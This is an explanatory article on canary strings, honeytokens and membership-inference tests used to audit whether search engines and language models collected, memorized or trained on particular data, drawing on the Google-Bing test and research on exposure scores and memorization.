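# Canaries and honeytokens: testing what AI systems memorize, retain and reuse

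## What is a canary audit, and what can it test?

A canary audit tests where data went. Someone plants a unique marker, the canary, in a text, a web page or a stream of user activity, then watches for it in places it could reach only if somebody had used that data. The name comes from the birds that coal miners used to warn them of gas. A honeytoken, a related device from computer security, is a decoy with no legitimate use, such as a fake password, that alerts its owner when anyone tries it. Researchers, publishers and companies now plant both to find out whether a model has memorized a text, whether a company trained on it, whether a service kept it or passed it on, and whether an AI agent accessed secrets it didn't need. The method is older than chatbots, and one well-documented use arose from a dispute between two search engine companies.

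### Google's test of Bing

In May 2010, engineers at Google noticed that Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had become unusually good at handling misspelled searches. When someone searched for "torsoraphy", Google corrected it to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed the Wikipedia article on it first. Bing listed the same article first without correcting the spelling. That October, the two engines' top-ten results also began to overlap more. This didn't prove that Bing was copying Google, since two good search engines should often agree, and Microsoft later attributed the October change to a new ranking algorithm. To test for copying, Google invented search terms for which the two engines could not return the same results by accident.

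Search Engine Land's *Google*, the February 2011 report that broke the story, describes how Google's engineers wrote one-off code to force a chosen page to the top of a chosen search. They made up about 100 search terms that returned nothing, or a few poor matches, on Google or Bing, and tied each to an unrelated real page. The term "hiybbprqag", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hiybbprqag*, led to a page about seating at a Los Angeles theater. From December 17, 2010, about 20 engineers ran the searches on laptops at home and clicked the top result. They used Microsoft's Internet Explorer with the optional Suggested Sites and Bing Toolbar features turned on. By December 31, some of the planted pages had begun to appear on Bing for the same terms. Google counted seven to nine, depending on when it checked.

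Microsoft's first response, Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011), called the test a "spy-novelesque stunt" that produced extreme outliers. It said that clickstream data, the record of where people go on the web, was a small piece of more than 1,000 signals and came from customers who had opted in. A day later, Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011) denied copying any competitor's results and likened the test to click fraud. In both posts, Microsoft conceded that it collected the clicks and used them to rank pages, but the two companies still disagreed over whether that counted as copying.

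So the test showed that what people typed into Google, and what they clicked there, could reach Microsoft and change what strangers saw on Bing. It did not show which of the two features carried the data, since the engineers had both switched on, or that Bing singled Google out. In a follow-up, Search Engine Land's *Bing*, Microsoft's staff said they drew on searches across many sites, including Amazon and eBay. The Google engineer Matt Cutts, in *My thoughts on this week’s debate*, countered with a Microsoft research paper that had extracted about 3 million spelling corrections from the web addresses of search pages. The paper is suggestive, but it is poor evidence of what Bing's live ranking did. A commenter on the post proposed a better experiment, which was to put an invented word on an unrelated website, click a link there, and see whether Bing picked that up too.

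Markers could not settle the separate question of whether users had consented to Microsoft collecting their browsing data. Microsoft's privacy policy disclosed that Suggested Sites sent the company the addresses of pages people visited, sometimes with their search terms. Search Engine Land concluded that users knew this technically but certainly not explicitly, and Cutts doubted that an average consumer who accepted site suggestions would expect it.

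A canary can fail to surface even when a system is using the data. More than 90 of the terms never surfaced, although the engineers had submitted them in the same way as the ones that did. Microsoft said the signal was often too weak for its algorithm to act on. If each term had an 8% chance of surfacing, an audit with only ten terms would have found nothing about 43% of the time, even though Microsoft was using the clicks.

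### How a marker becomes evidence

Audits of AI systems still follow this design. Each invented pairing existed in only one place, so nobody could arrive at it independently. Map publishers relied on the same property when they drew streets that did not exist, because a rival's map with the same street was very probably a copy. Google also knew how the pairings had reached Bing, because its own engineers ran the searches on machines they had set up for the purpose. It could then look for the pairings on Bing's public results page. Many AI audits fail at this last step, because a company can hold data for years without any outward sign of it.

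The weakest part of the test was its control. Google compared Bing's results before and after the test, and the invented terms had initially returned little or nothing. A stricter design would have included some invented terms that had pages planted on Google but that nobody searched for.

For a language model the equivalent is a held-out canary, a marker made by the same random process as the planted ones but never released. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, give a definition that explains why it matters. They measure memorization of an example as the difference the example makes to the model's performance on that same example:

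memorization = average performance with the example in the training data − average performance with it left out

The direct way to find the second term is to retrain the model without the example, but outsiders can't do this and developers can rarely afford to. An audit can instead use a held-out canary, a string the model was never trained on. The model's behavior on that string gives an estimate of how it would have behaved on the planted canary without training on it.

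### Four meanings of "the AI has my data"

People who say this may mean any of four things, and each calls for a different marker. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) similarly divide privacy incidents into leaks of text from a trained model, leaks of chats through the company holding them, and leaks that occur when an AI agent handles retrieved documents. Nearly half of the 1,322 AI privacy papers they reviewed dealt with leaks from training.

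The provider may log a prompt that reaches its server and keep it for days or years, unless a zero-data-retention agreement applies, under which it promises to store nothing. A canary is a poor test of whether the prompt was stored. Its unique phrase makes the log entry easy to find for an inspector who can search the log or a user who obtains an export, but if nobody opens the log, no one else can tell whether it exists.

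An employee, a contractor or another company that handled the prompt may have read it. Mireshghallah and Li reported that, in autumn 2025, human reviewers would read and annotate conversations under Google's terms for its Gemini apps. They also reported that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models, had offered free models that logged every prompt. A honeytoken can help test for this kind of access. For example, the owner can put a web address in one prompt and nowhere else, and get an alert if anyone follows the link. Software also opens links for previews and virus checks, so an alert shows that something acted on the text, but not whether a person saw it.

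The company may have trained on it, meaning the text helped set the numbers inside a later model. The Bing test is closest to this case, because Microsoft's ranking system used the clicks it collected. To detect training, an auditor plants random strings, waits for a model trained after the planting, and compares its behavior on planted and held-out strings. The wait can last months, and the trace may be faint. Mireshghallah and Li argue that word-for-word recall is a minor risk for text that appears fewer than four times in a model's main training data. An auditor may therefore find nothing even though the company used the text.

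The product may instead have fetched the text while answering a question, which is retrieval. A tester can check for this by putting an invented fact on a new web page as a marker, and the result can come quickly. Reddit (2025), in a court complaint over the AI search company Perplexity, compared its own test to the marked bills used to catch bank robbers. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity denies training AI models as Cloudflare documents stealth crawlers*, Reddit alleged that it made a post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity's answers contained it within hours. Perplexity replied that it has never trained AI models on content. That reply is compatible with Reddit's allegation, because the test concerned retrieval.

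Where a marker is hidden also affects which route a match points to. A match with Reddit's post pointed to Google's search results. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, put its markers on newly bought domains that no search engine had indexed, so when Perplexity described their contents, the likelier explanation was that something had visited the pages directly. Perplexity disputes those findings.

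### How a honeytoken credential works

*PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) describes honeytokens as artificial digital assets with no legitimate operational purpose. It credits the security specialist Lance Spitzner with four categories: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials. Synthetic credentials come up most often with AI systems, usually as a real key to an empty account.

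The owner opens an account with a cloud provider, puts nothing in it and removes its permissions. The owner then creates an access key for the account and leaves it in a configuration file, a code repository or a prompt. The provider recognizes the key, but when someone tries it, the provider refuses the request or returns nothing of value. The provider also logs the key's identifier, the time, the network address and the attempted action, and a rule on the log alerts the owner. Since no use of the key is expected, a single use is worth investigating. An owner who makes a separate key for every hiding place can also tell which copy leaked.

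Contact with a decoy is not always a violation, though Weinberg treats it as an unambiguous one. A scanner that hunts for exposed passwords may try the key to see whether it works, and so may a puzzled colleague. The network address in the alert may belong to a rented server that hides the real user. The absence of an alert is even weaker evidence, because a thief can copy a key without trying it, or recognize it as a decoy. An AI model that reads the key and does nothing with it also sets off no alert. The timing of an alert can mislead too. A model that memorized the key in training might repeat it a year later to a stranger who tries it, and the resulting alert would look much like one from a leaked log.

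### What a model's probabilities add

Tests of whether a language model was trained on a given text depend on how the model produces text. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. To write, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and repeats.

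The same probabilities can score a text that already exists. The auditor looks up the probability that the model gave to each token in light of the ones before it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, but the product soon becomes tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood:

log-likelihood = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + … + log p(token n, given all earlier tokens)

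Perplexity converts the average into a number that is easier to interpret. With base-2 logarithms, it equals 2 raised to the power of (−log-likelihood ÷ n). A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a canary contains a random six-digit number and each digit is one token. A model that never met the number can do no better on average than one in ten for each digit. That makes one in a million for the whole, a log-likelihood of about −19.9 and a perplexity of 10. Now suppose that training on the canary raises each digit's probability to one in five. The log-likelihood climbs to about −13.9, the perplexity falls to 5, and the full number becomes 64 times as likely as before. An auditor with access to the probabilities can read that change off directly. One who sees only answers has to wait for the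 model to write the number out, which would happen about once in 15,600 tries. (Exposure, the standard measure for planted secrets, ranks the planted number against all its possible rivals.)

Low perplexity alone is weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular text. A proverb has low perplexity whether or not the company trained on a particular book that quotes it, which is one reason auditors prefer random strings.

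Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probability it assigns to every token. A company that sells online access to its model may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or none, and a chat app normally shows only text. When only text is available, the auditor can supply the opening of a marked passage and check whether the model continues it word for word. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) calls text that passes this test "discoverably memorized" and notes that most researchers use a 50-token opening and a 50-token continuation. The auditor also has to turn off web search, because otherwise they may mistake text from a page the app has just fetched for text the model memorized.

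### Counting the errors

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behavior whether an item was in its training data. The test produces a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which it counts as a yes.

Suppose a test scores eight documents, four of which a company used for training. The used documents score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the unused ones score 8, 5, 4 and 2. If the auditor reports every document scoring above 5.5 as used, the test catches three of the four used documents, a true-positive rate of 75%. It wrongly reports one of the four unused documents, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the cutoff to 8.5 lowers the false-positive rate to zero, but it also lowers the true-positive rate to 25%.

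The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the test's performance across all possible cutoffs in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen used document scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one. Here the used document scores higher in 11 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test can have a good AUC even when most of its positives are false. Suppose the auditor applies the lower cutoff to 10,000 documents, of which the company used 100. At the same error rates, the test flags 75 used documents and 2,475 unused ones, so 97% of its positives are false. The false-positive rate of zero at the higher cutoff is weak evidence, because it was measured on only four unused documents. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, an auditor needs to test about 300 unused documents and get no false positives.

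With random markers, the auditor can generate as many unused items as the test needs. If one planted canary is ranked against 99 held-out ones, a model that never trained on the planted one will still rank it first one time in 100, so this rank test has a false-positive rate of 1%.

That guarantee depends on the random draw, and audits that only look for a matching word have to estimate the risk of coincidence instead. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) served different invented facts to each visitor to their websites and then questioned chatbots about the sites. They drew each fact from at least 1,000 values, so they put the chance of an accidental match at about one in 1,000 for one fact and one in a million for two. They disregarded any visitor linked to a chatbot by only one fact. This was sensible because the one-in-1,000 figure is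 the chance of matching one particular visitor, and an average site had 592. Even the smallest pool held 4,761 values, so a chatbot that made up a value from that pool would have had roughly a one-in-eight chance of matching some visitor's marker. Chatbots also produce some values more often than others. For example, a chatbot might mention that its knowledge ends in 2024 when 2024 was one of the markers. Seiden and colleagues eventually discarded every match that relied on a number.

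## How do planted canaries measure what a model has memorized?

A developer that controls its own training data can draw a secret at random, train a model on it, and compare the probability the model assigns to that secret with the probabilities it assigns to the others that could have been drawn. The developer therefore doesn't have to estimate how often a model would produce the secret by coincidence. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method, which has since become a standard audit for language models.

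The researchers first added one sentence containing a social security number to the Penn Treebank, about 5 megabytes of financial news, and trained a small network on it to predict the next character. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. They later rounded each of the network's roughly 600,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 8 bits and could still recover a planted secret. At that size, the network is about a third as large as the compressed articles, so it had not simply stored them all.

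### From a planted secret to a score

The auditor chooses a format, a fixed sentence with a gap in it, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. Software draws the digits at random, and the auditor adds the finished sentence to the training data a chosen number of times. Training then runs as it would for the real product. Afterwards, the auditor computes the model's log-likelihood for the sentence with every possible number in the gap and sorts the results from most to least likely. The planted number's position in that list is its rank, and rank 1 means that the model assigns it the highest likelihood.

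One of Carlini and colleagues' models gave the planted number, 281265017, the highest log-likelihood, −14.6. The second-ranked number differed by a single digit and had a log-likelihood of −18.6, making it about 15 times less likely.

Exposure turns the rank into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

A nine-digit secret has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9, so a secret at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits, in the middle of the list it is 1 bit, and in last place it is 0. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses a thief needs. A thief who tries numbers in the model's order reaches a secret at rank 1,000 on the thousandth try, whereas blind guessing would take 500 million tries on average.

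Because the secret is chosen at random, a model that never trained on it has only a one in 1,024 chance of giving it an exposure score of at least 10 bits, and about a one in a million chance of giving it at least 20.

Exposure does not measure how often the model will write the secret. In the example above, the planted number began with 2, but the model rated 0 as the most likely first digit, so software that always picks the most likely next digit would have written a different number. Auditors also cannot compare exposure scores across formats, because a four-digit code can never score above 13.3 bits, however well the model has learned it.

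Ranking a billion candidates is feasible with a small model. For 16-digit credit card numbers, Carlini and colleagues estimated that ranking every candidate would take one graphics processor 4,100 years. An auditor can instead score a random sample of alternatives and find the share that are at least as likely as the canary. If 10 out of 10,000 are, the share is one in 1,000 and the exposure is about 10 bits. If none are, the auditor can conclude only that the exposure is probably high.

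For those cases the researchers fitted a skew-normal curve, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the sample's scores and calculated how much of the curve lay beyond the canary's score. A statistical test on a million samples found no mismatch between the curve and the real scores, though such tests are least sensitive in the far tail, where this estimate comes from. The curve also has no end, so an estimated exposure can exceed the true maximum, which is why some of the figures below are above 30 for a nine-digit secret.

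### What the first experiments found

To check that high exposure meant real danger, Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that repeatedly extends the most likely partial secret. It found a fully memorized nine-digit number in about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models trained on the Penn Treebank, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. A lower score is not necessarily safe, because an exposure of 20 still leaves only about 1,000 candidates, which may be few enough for a thief who can test them elsewhere.

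Memorization started early in training. In a run on a tenth of the Penn Treebank, exposure reached 3 bits after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In another run, exposure peaked at the tenth pass, when the model also predicted unseen text best, so training for too long did not cause the memorization. Training choices that barely changed accuracy had large effects on exposure. When the researchers raised the number of examples the smallest network processed at once from 16 to 1,024, exposure rose from 1.7 to 15.7.

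The largest test involved Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Google had trained it on the emails of millions of users, so it could in principle have suggested one person's private phrase to a stranger. Each canary was a string of five or seven random words, with the outer four as known context and the middle one or three as the secret. The researchers planted the canaries between one and 10,000 times in training runs of about a billion sequences. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Even with 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, far too little for extraction. This was reassuring for Google, which could rerun the test whenever it changed the model, but outsiders could not repeat it.

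Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. The Enron emails, which a US energy regulator released during its investigation of the company, contain social security and credit card numbers that employees had sent one another. The researchers trained a separate model on each of these employees' emails and searched for ten of the numbers. They extracted one of the six social security numbers and two of the four card numbers. The other seven had exposures between 10 and 36 bits, so each ranked within about the top thousandth of its possible values. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the form of the number and the words around it, which a real thief may not.

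Several common remedies failed. Weight decay and dropout, two techniques that limit how closely a model fits its training data, did not stop extraction. Filters that delete anything resembling a secret miss those with unfamiliar formats or typing errors, and an automatic filter built for the study also missed some. Training with differential privacy did work, cutting the estimated exposure in the Penn Treebank model from 31 bits to less than 4.

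### What makes a model memorize more

Those networks were tiny by current standards. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions mixed in. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the items with no copies served as held-out canaries.

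More copies led to more memorization, but the same number of copies generally produced less of it in the models trained on more data (500 billion tokens), which fits the Smart Compose result. The number of copies needed to detect memorization also depends on the test. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the likelihood that an 8-billion-parameter model assigned to it, but a difference in word-for-word recall appeared only at 16 copies. An auditor who could see only the model's text would have missed the effect of four copies.

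Larger models memorize more. At the same number of copies, Wei and colleagues' larger models outperformed the smaller ones on every task. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that within a family of models, each doubling in size adds a roughly constant amount to the share of text memorized. The share varied widely between families, though, and more capable models did not always memorize a larger share. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) suggests that larger models may memorize more because continued training erases less of what they have already stored.

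Memorization also depends on when the canaries appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained some 1-billion-parameter models with the extra items confined to one part of the run. The finished model had not memorized items that appeared only in the first quarter, but when they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained on them throughout. A company could therefore train on every canary in an early batch of data and still pass an audit.

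Copies are hard to count because the web is full of near-duplicates. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) examined The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Of the sequences that occurred exactly 32 times, one in ten had more than 32 additional near-copies, and the search gave only a minimum count. Some of the memorization that studies attribute to exact copies may therefore come from near-copies. Rewording a text does not protect the facts in it. At high repetition, an attacker who knew only a name extracted more personal details from Wei and colleagues' larger model when it had trained on paraphrased biographies than when it had trained on identical ones.

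*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a model could still reproduce, word for word, a significant number of 1,000 sequences that had been removed from its training data. So even an exact reproduction of ordinary text does not prove that the model trained on that passage. Reproducing a newly generated random string is better evidence, because the string has no near-copies except those that someone made after it was planted.

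### Why the same number of copies can give opposite results

In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (October 2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the result depends strongly on how an auditor builds and places the canary. They studied supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on pairs of requests and answers. This trains the model to predict the answer, with the request serving only as context.

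In their simplest experiment, the request contained a rough email, and the answer contained a polished version that always ended with a four-digit code. The researchers varied whether the request showed the code, replaced it with a redaction mark, or gave it in an encoded form such as binary. After training, they hid the code and ranked it against all 10,000 possibilities.

Models that had seen the code in the request learned to copy it and retained almost nothing. The researchers repeated the test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, while training it to sort banking questions. When the request showed the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 copies, close to the 1 bit expected from chance. It reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 copies when the code was hidden. Similarly, exposure in a model that reads screenshots was 1.4 bits after 128 copies with a visible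 code, but reached the maximum after four copies with a hidden one. Exposure for encoded codes generally fell in between.

To confirm that the models were copying, the researchers put a different code in the request, and the banking model returned the new code every time. An audit that leaves the secret in the prompt can therefore mistake copying for memorization. An audit can also underestimate memorization. A developer who plants phone numbers in both requests and answers might find no trace of them and wrongly conclude that the model would not memorize a number that appeared only in answers.

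The effect of timing changed with the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of examples changes the model's parameters. The table shows the median exposure, in bits, of canaries that GPT-OSS-20B was trained on eight times.

| Learning rate | First fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling over the run | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

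The last canaries seen in training left the strongest trace when the learning rate was constant but almost none when it fell, presumably because each late example then changed the parameters so little. An outsider who does not know a company's learning-rate schedule cannot tell which pattern to expect.

Canaries also affected one another. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries with four copies had a median exposure of 3.36 bits when every canary had four copies, and 13.29 bits when the training data also included canaries with more copies. Wei and colleagues had found little such interference. In their tests, models given only one kind of inserted text behaved like the model given all kinds.

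The two results may be compatible. Wei and colleagues' insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training data, and they tested whether biographies, for example, affected book passages. The OpenAI canaries shared a single format and made up a much larger share of a small dataset. A model that has learned from frequent canaries that a name goes with a code may learn the rare ones more easily, although Schwarzschild and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. A developer that plants canaries at several doses in one run to find the lowest dose that leaves a trace may therefore underestimate that dose.

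### Do random strings behave like personal data?

Critics of canaries object that testing a model with random strings shows little about how readily it memorizes people's secrets, which usually appear in ordinary sentences. A developer could overestimate the risk, because a model can learn a random string only by rote, or underestimate it, because a detail that fits familiar patterns may be easier to learn.

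*Privacy Regularization* (Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues, 2021) compared strings of five random words with real passages from a collection of corporate emails. A lightly trained model could reproduce very few of the random strings but more of the real passages, which were grammatical. A model with more training had memorized most of the random strings as well.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, on Enron emails and tested several types of canary, including random tokens, real Enron emails, made-up personal details in a fixed template, and emails that a language model had written with its randomness turned up. For each type, they planted 3,000 canaries and held out another 3,000. With fewer than 30 copies, random tokens were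 harder to detect than the most random of the model-written emails. When Gemma had to complete a canary from its first 50 tokens, emails written with moderate randomness leaked most.

The model did not memorize the oddest canaries best. This may be because Mitchell and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money, and the set was too small to learn pure noise. As they enlarged it, the canaries that the model memorized best became more random. A developer who tested the smaller set with only random strings would have underestimated what an attacker could detect.

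The best canary also depends on how the data could leak. Some companies release text written by a model instead of the model itself. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) found that canaries with an ordinary opening and an unlikely ending left a clearer trace in such text than the canaries the model memorized best. The ordinary opening made the model more likely to write something related.

Memorization also varies within personal data. Wei and colleagues found that a model may memorize one fact from a biography and miss another, and that jobs, email addresses and identification codes behave differently. Results also depend on what the attacker already knows. An attacker who had the rest of a biography could pick out a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy after 16 copies, but one who had only the name succeeded far less often. A single canary score therefore can't represent all of these cases.

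In *Secrets Everywhere* (August 2026), Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck questioned whether planted canaries reveal anything about how models memorize real records. They audited models that predict where a person will go next. Such a model has to learn a commuter's route home but should not reveal it, so the usual distinction between useful patterns and meaningless secrets does not hold. The researchers tested seven model variants, using location records from Shanghai, Shenzhen and an urban area in Japan. They trained each variant on 2,000 three-day trajectories and, in the main test, ranked every trajectory against at least 100 unseen ones with a similar pattern of movement.

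With one simple network, 67% of the Shenzhen trajectories ranked in the top tenth of their comparison group, compared with 22% in Shanghai and 89% in Japan. Median exposure was 4.2 bits in Shenzhen, 1.8 in Shanghai and 5.6 in Japan. In Shenzhen, the trajectories of people with the most regular routines were memorized most, although random canaries imitate rare and irregular data. The researchers then planted a trajectory of random places and ranked it against 10,000 others. Its score was near the bottom of the range for real trajectories in one model and well above the typical real score in two others.

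This is a serious warning, but the comparison has weaknesses. A single canary gives a noisy measurement of a model. The real trajectories also weren't chosen at random. The researchers trained on a representative trajectory from each group of similar ones, so the share in the top tenth might not have been 10% even without memorization. A model might also rank a trajectory highly because other people in the training data visited the same places, not because it memorized that person's route.

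*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) argues that random canaries avoid an ambiguity in testing models that generate artificial health records. A model that correctly completes a patient's history may have memorized the patient or just learned how the disease usually develops. But medical knowledge cannot explain why a model repeatedly returns a random code that an auditor attached to that patient. The paper still treats the canary as a stand-in whose relationship to real leaks needs testing, and it does not propose dropping tests on the records themselves.

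Carlini and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by advising auditors to use highly unusual canaries to approximate the worst case and more natural ones for the average case. However, Mitchell and colleagues' results show that highly unusual canaries can fail to approximate the worst case. Carlini and colleagues' Enron experiment also showed that models memorize secrets nobody planted. It did not show that a given canary score corresponds to a given risk for real records, and Schwarzschild and colleagues say their own measurements cannot establish this either.

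Canaries may be more useful for choosing between ways of training a model. Carlini and colleagues trained many versions of a model on Wikipedia text to which they had added five copies of a canary. They could extract the canary from the most accurate version, but other versions were nearly as accurate and memorized it far less. It would make sense for a developer to pick one of those, provided that it also memorizes less of the users' data. Kouam and colleagues' results give reason to check this. The developer can do so by planting canaries that resemble its users' records and testing them alongside a sample of the real records.

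## Can anyone show that unmarked text was in the training data?

A planted canary is good evidence because the auditor drew it at random before training began. Most people who suspect a company of training on their work planted nothing. A novelist, for example, has only the published novel and has to infer from the model's behavior whether the company trained on it. Researchers have worked on this kind of inference, called membership inference, for a decade. Their tests have done poorly on large language models, and many reported successes had a cause other than the text being in the training data.

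### From a raw score to a calibrated one

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) studied classifiers, which sort records into categories. They trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's predictions on its own training records differ from its predictions on new ones. The method worked against models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so merely being in it reveals something private.

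The simplest test for a language model is whether the text's average log-likelihood per token is above a cutoff. This takes one pass through the model and requires access to its token probabilities. It has the same weakness as low perplexity, because a proverb scores well in any model.

Researchers have tried several corrections that take little computation. One divides the score by the size of the text after file compression, because predictable text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, averages only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a model will assign very low probabilities to a few words in a passage it never trained on. A third compares the score with that of a second language model, which should have trained on similar text but not on the same documents. This is hard to arrange when every developer collects text from the same web.

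The strongest tests work out what the score would have been without the text. The auditor trains many reference models in the same way as the suspect model, some with the text and some without it. A simple version uses only the models trained without it:

z = (suspect model's score − average reference score) ÷ standard deviation of the reference scores

Suppose a paragraph scores −2.1 in the suspect model, while the reference models average −2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The score is three standard deviations above the average, so its z is 3. If the reference scores follow a bell curve, a model that never trained on the paragraph would score that high about once in 740 times. A proverb that scores −0.6 in the suspect model has a z of zero if it also averages −0.6 in the reference models, even though its raw score is much higher than the paragraph's.

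For this calibration, the auditor has to know roughly how the company built its model and what kind of data it used, then pay to train dozens of imitations. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) replaced the reference models with similar items that were not used in training. They assumed that the suspect model responds to these neighbors much as it would have responded to the item itself if it had not been trained on it. Their method recovered much of the lost accuracy, but they tested it only on small image classifiers.

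### Weak results on language models

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested five of the less compute-intensive methods on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on The Pile. On text other than computer code, no method reached an AUC of 0.6 on any of the models. On the largest model, the plain likelihood test scored 0.513 across the whole of The Pile, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the comparison with a second model scored 0.558.

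Duan and colleagues found two main reasons. Developers train large models on enormous datasets, usually for about one pass, so each document has little effect on the model. Unused text also often overlaps with used text. In the average unused Wikipedia sample, 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared somewhere in the training data, and for code the figure was 76.9%. When the researchers changed a few words of a used text, the tests confidently classified it as unused. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had reported the opposite error, in which tests classified unused items as used because they closely resembled used ones. A company accused of training on one exact document could cite either result in court to challenge the claim.

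These experiments left open whether better tests would succeed. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on web text in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models on random halves of a fixed pool of documents, so that about half the models had trained on any given document. They then compared the suspect model's score on a document with the scores of the reference models that had trained on it and those that had not. The table shows the results for models that made one pass through about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of training compute well.

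| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

So strong tests find a signal, but it is modest even under ideal conditions. As with planted canaries, repetition strengthens it. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC reached 0.797 after ten passes. The test also did better on documents that came late in training.

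The results for individual documents were unstable, and shuffling the training data differently could change the verdict on many of them. Of the 1,000 documents that the test rated most likely to have been used, only 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from a random choice. A lawsuit over one article would need much better odds. Nobody has run this test on a leading commercial model, because it would mean training the model dozens of times.

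### Tests that detected the date

Yet several papers had reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models. Many of them used WikiMIA, a dataset that labels Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as used in training and pages about events from 2023 onward as unused. The labels are probably right for a model trained between those dates, but whether the model trained on the pages isn't the only difference between the two groups.

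Suppose a publisher suspects that a company trained a model on its 2022 articles. The publisher scores 100 of them, along with 100 articles it wrote in 2025, after the company had finished the model. With a suitable score cutoff, the test flags 80 of the 2022 articles and 10 of the 2025 ones. The publisher reports a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

Now suppose the company never used any of the publisher's articles, and the 2022 articles score higher because the model learned about that year's events from other newspapers. To find this out, the publisher would need articles that it wrote in 2022 and never released. If the test flags 80 of 100 of those too, its false-positive rate for 2022 articles is 80%, and its results are not evidence that the model was trained on the publisher's articles. A program that flags any article that mentions no date after 2022 might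 separate the two original groups even better, without using the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built programs of this kind for eight published datasets. On WikiMIA, at a false-positive rate of 5%, the best published test caught 43.2% of the texts used in training. Checking the dates mentioned in each text caught 52.3%, and a classifier that looked only at which words appeared caught 94.7%. For one set of scientific papers, they flagged every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later. This caught 10.6% of the papers used in training with no false positives, while the best published test caught 5.9% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

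Some of the margins were tiny, such as an AUC of 79.9% against 79.6% on another Wikipedia dataset. Even these matter because a test that uses the model should beat one that doesn't. The blind programs show that the published tests could have relied on dates in these datasets, but don't prove that they did.

In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues found more direct evidence. They replaced WikiMIA's older texts, which had supposedly been used in training, with Wikipedia passages that the Pythia developers had held out of training. Neither group then contained text the model had trained on, so a sound test should have had an AUC of about 0.5, but Min-K% scored 0.7.

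Researchers can make a cleaner comparison when a developer publishes its training data, the order of the data and snapshots of the unfinished model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared documents used in training before a Pythia snapshot with documents used after it. The developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups differed only by chance, and the blind classifiers could not tell them apart. The six membership tests also failed to do so on models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with a highest AUC of 0.513 (standard error 0.013). The six did not include Hayes and colleagues' method, which would have required training many more models.

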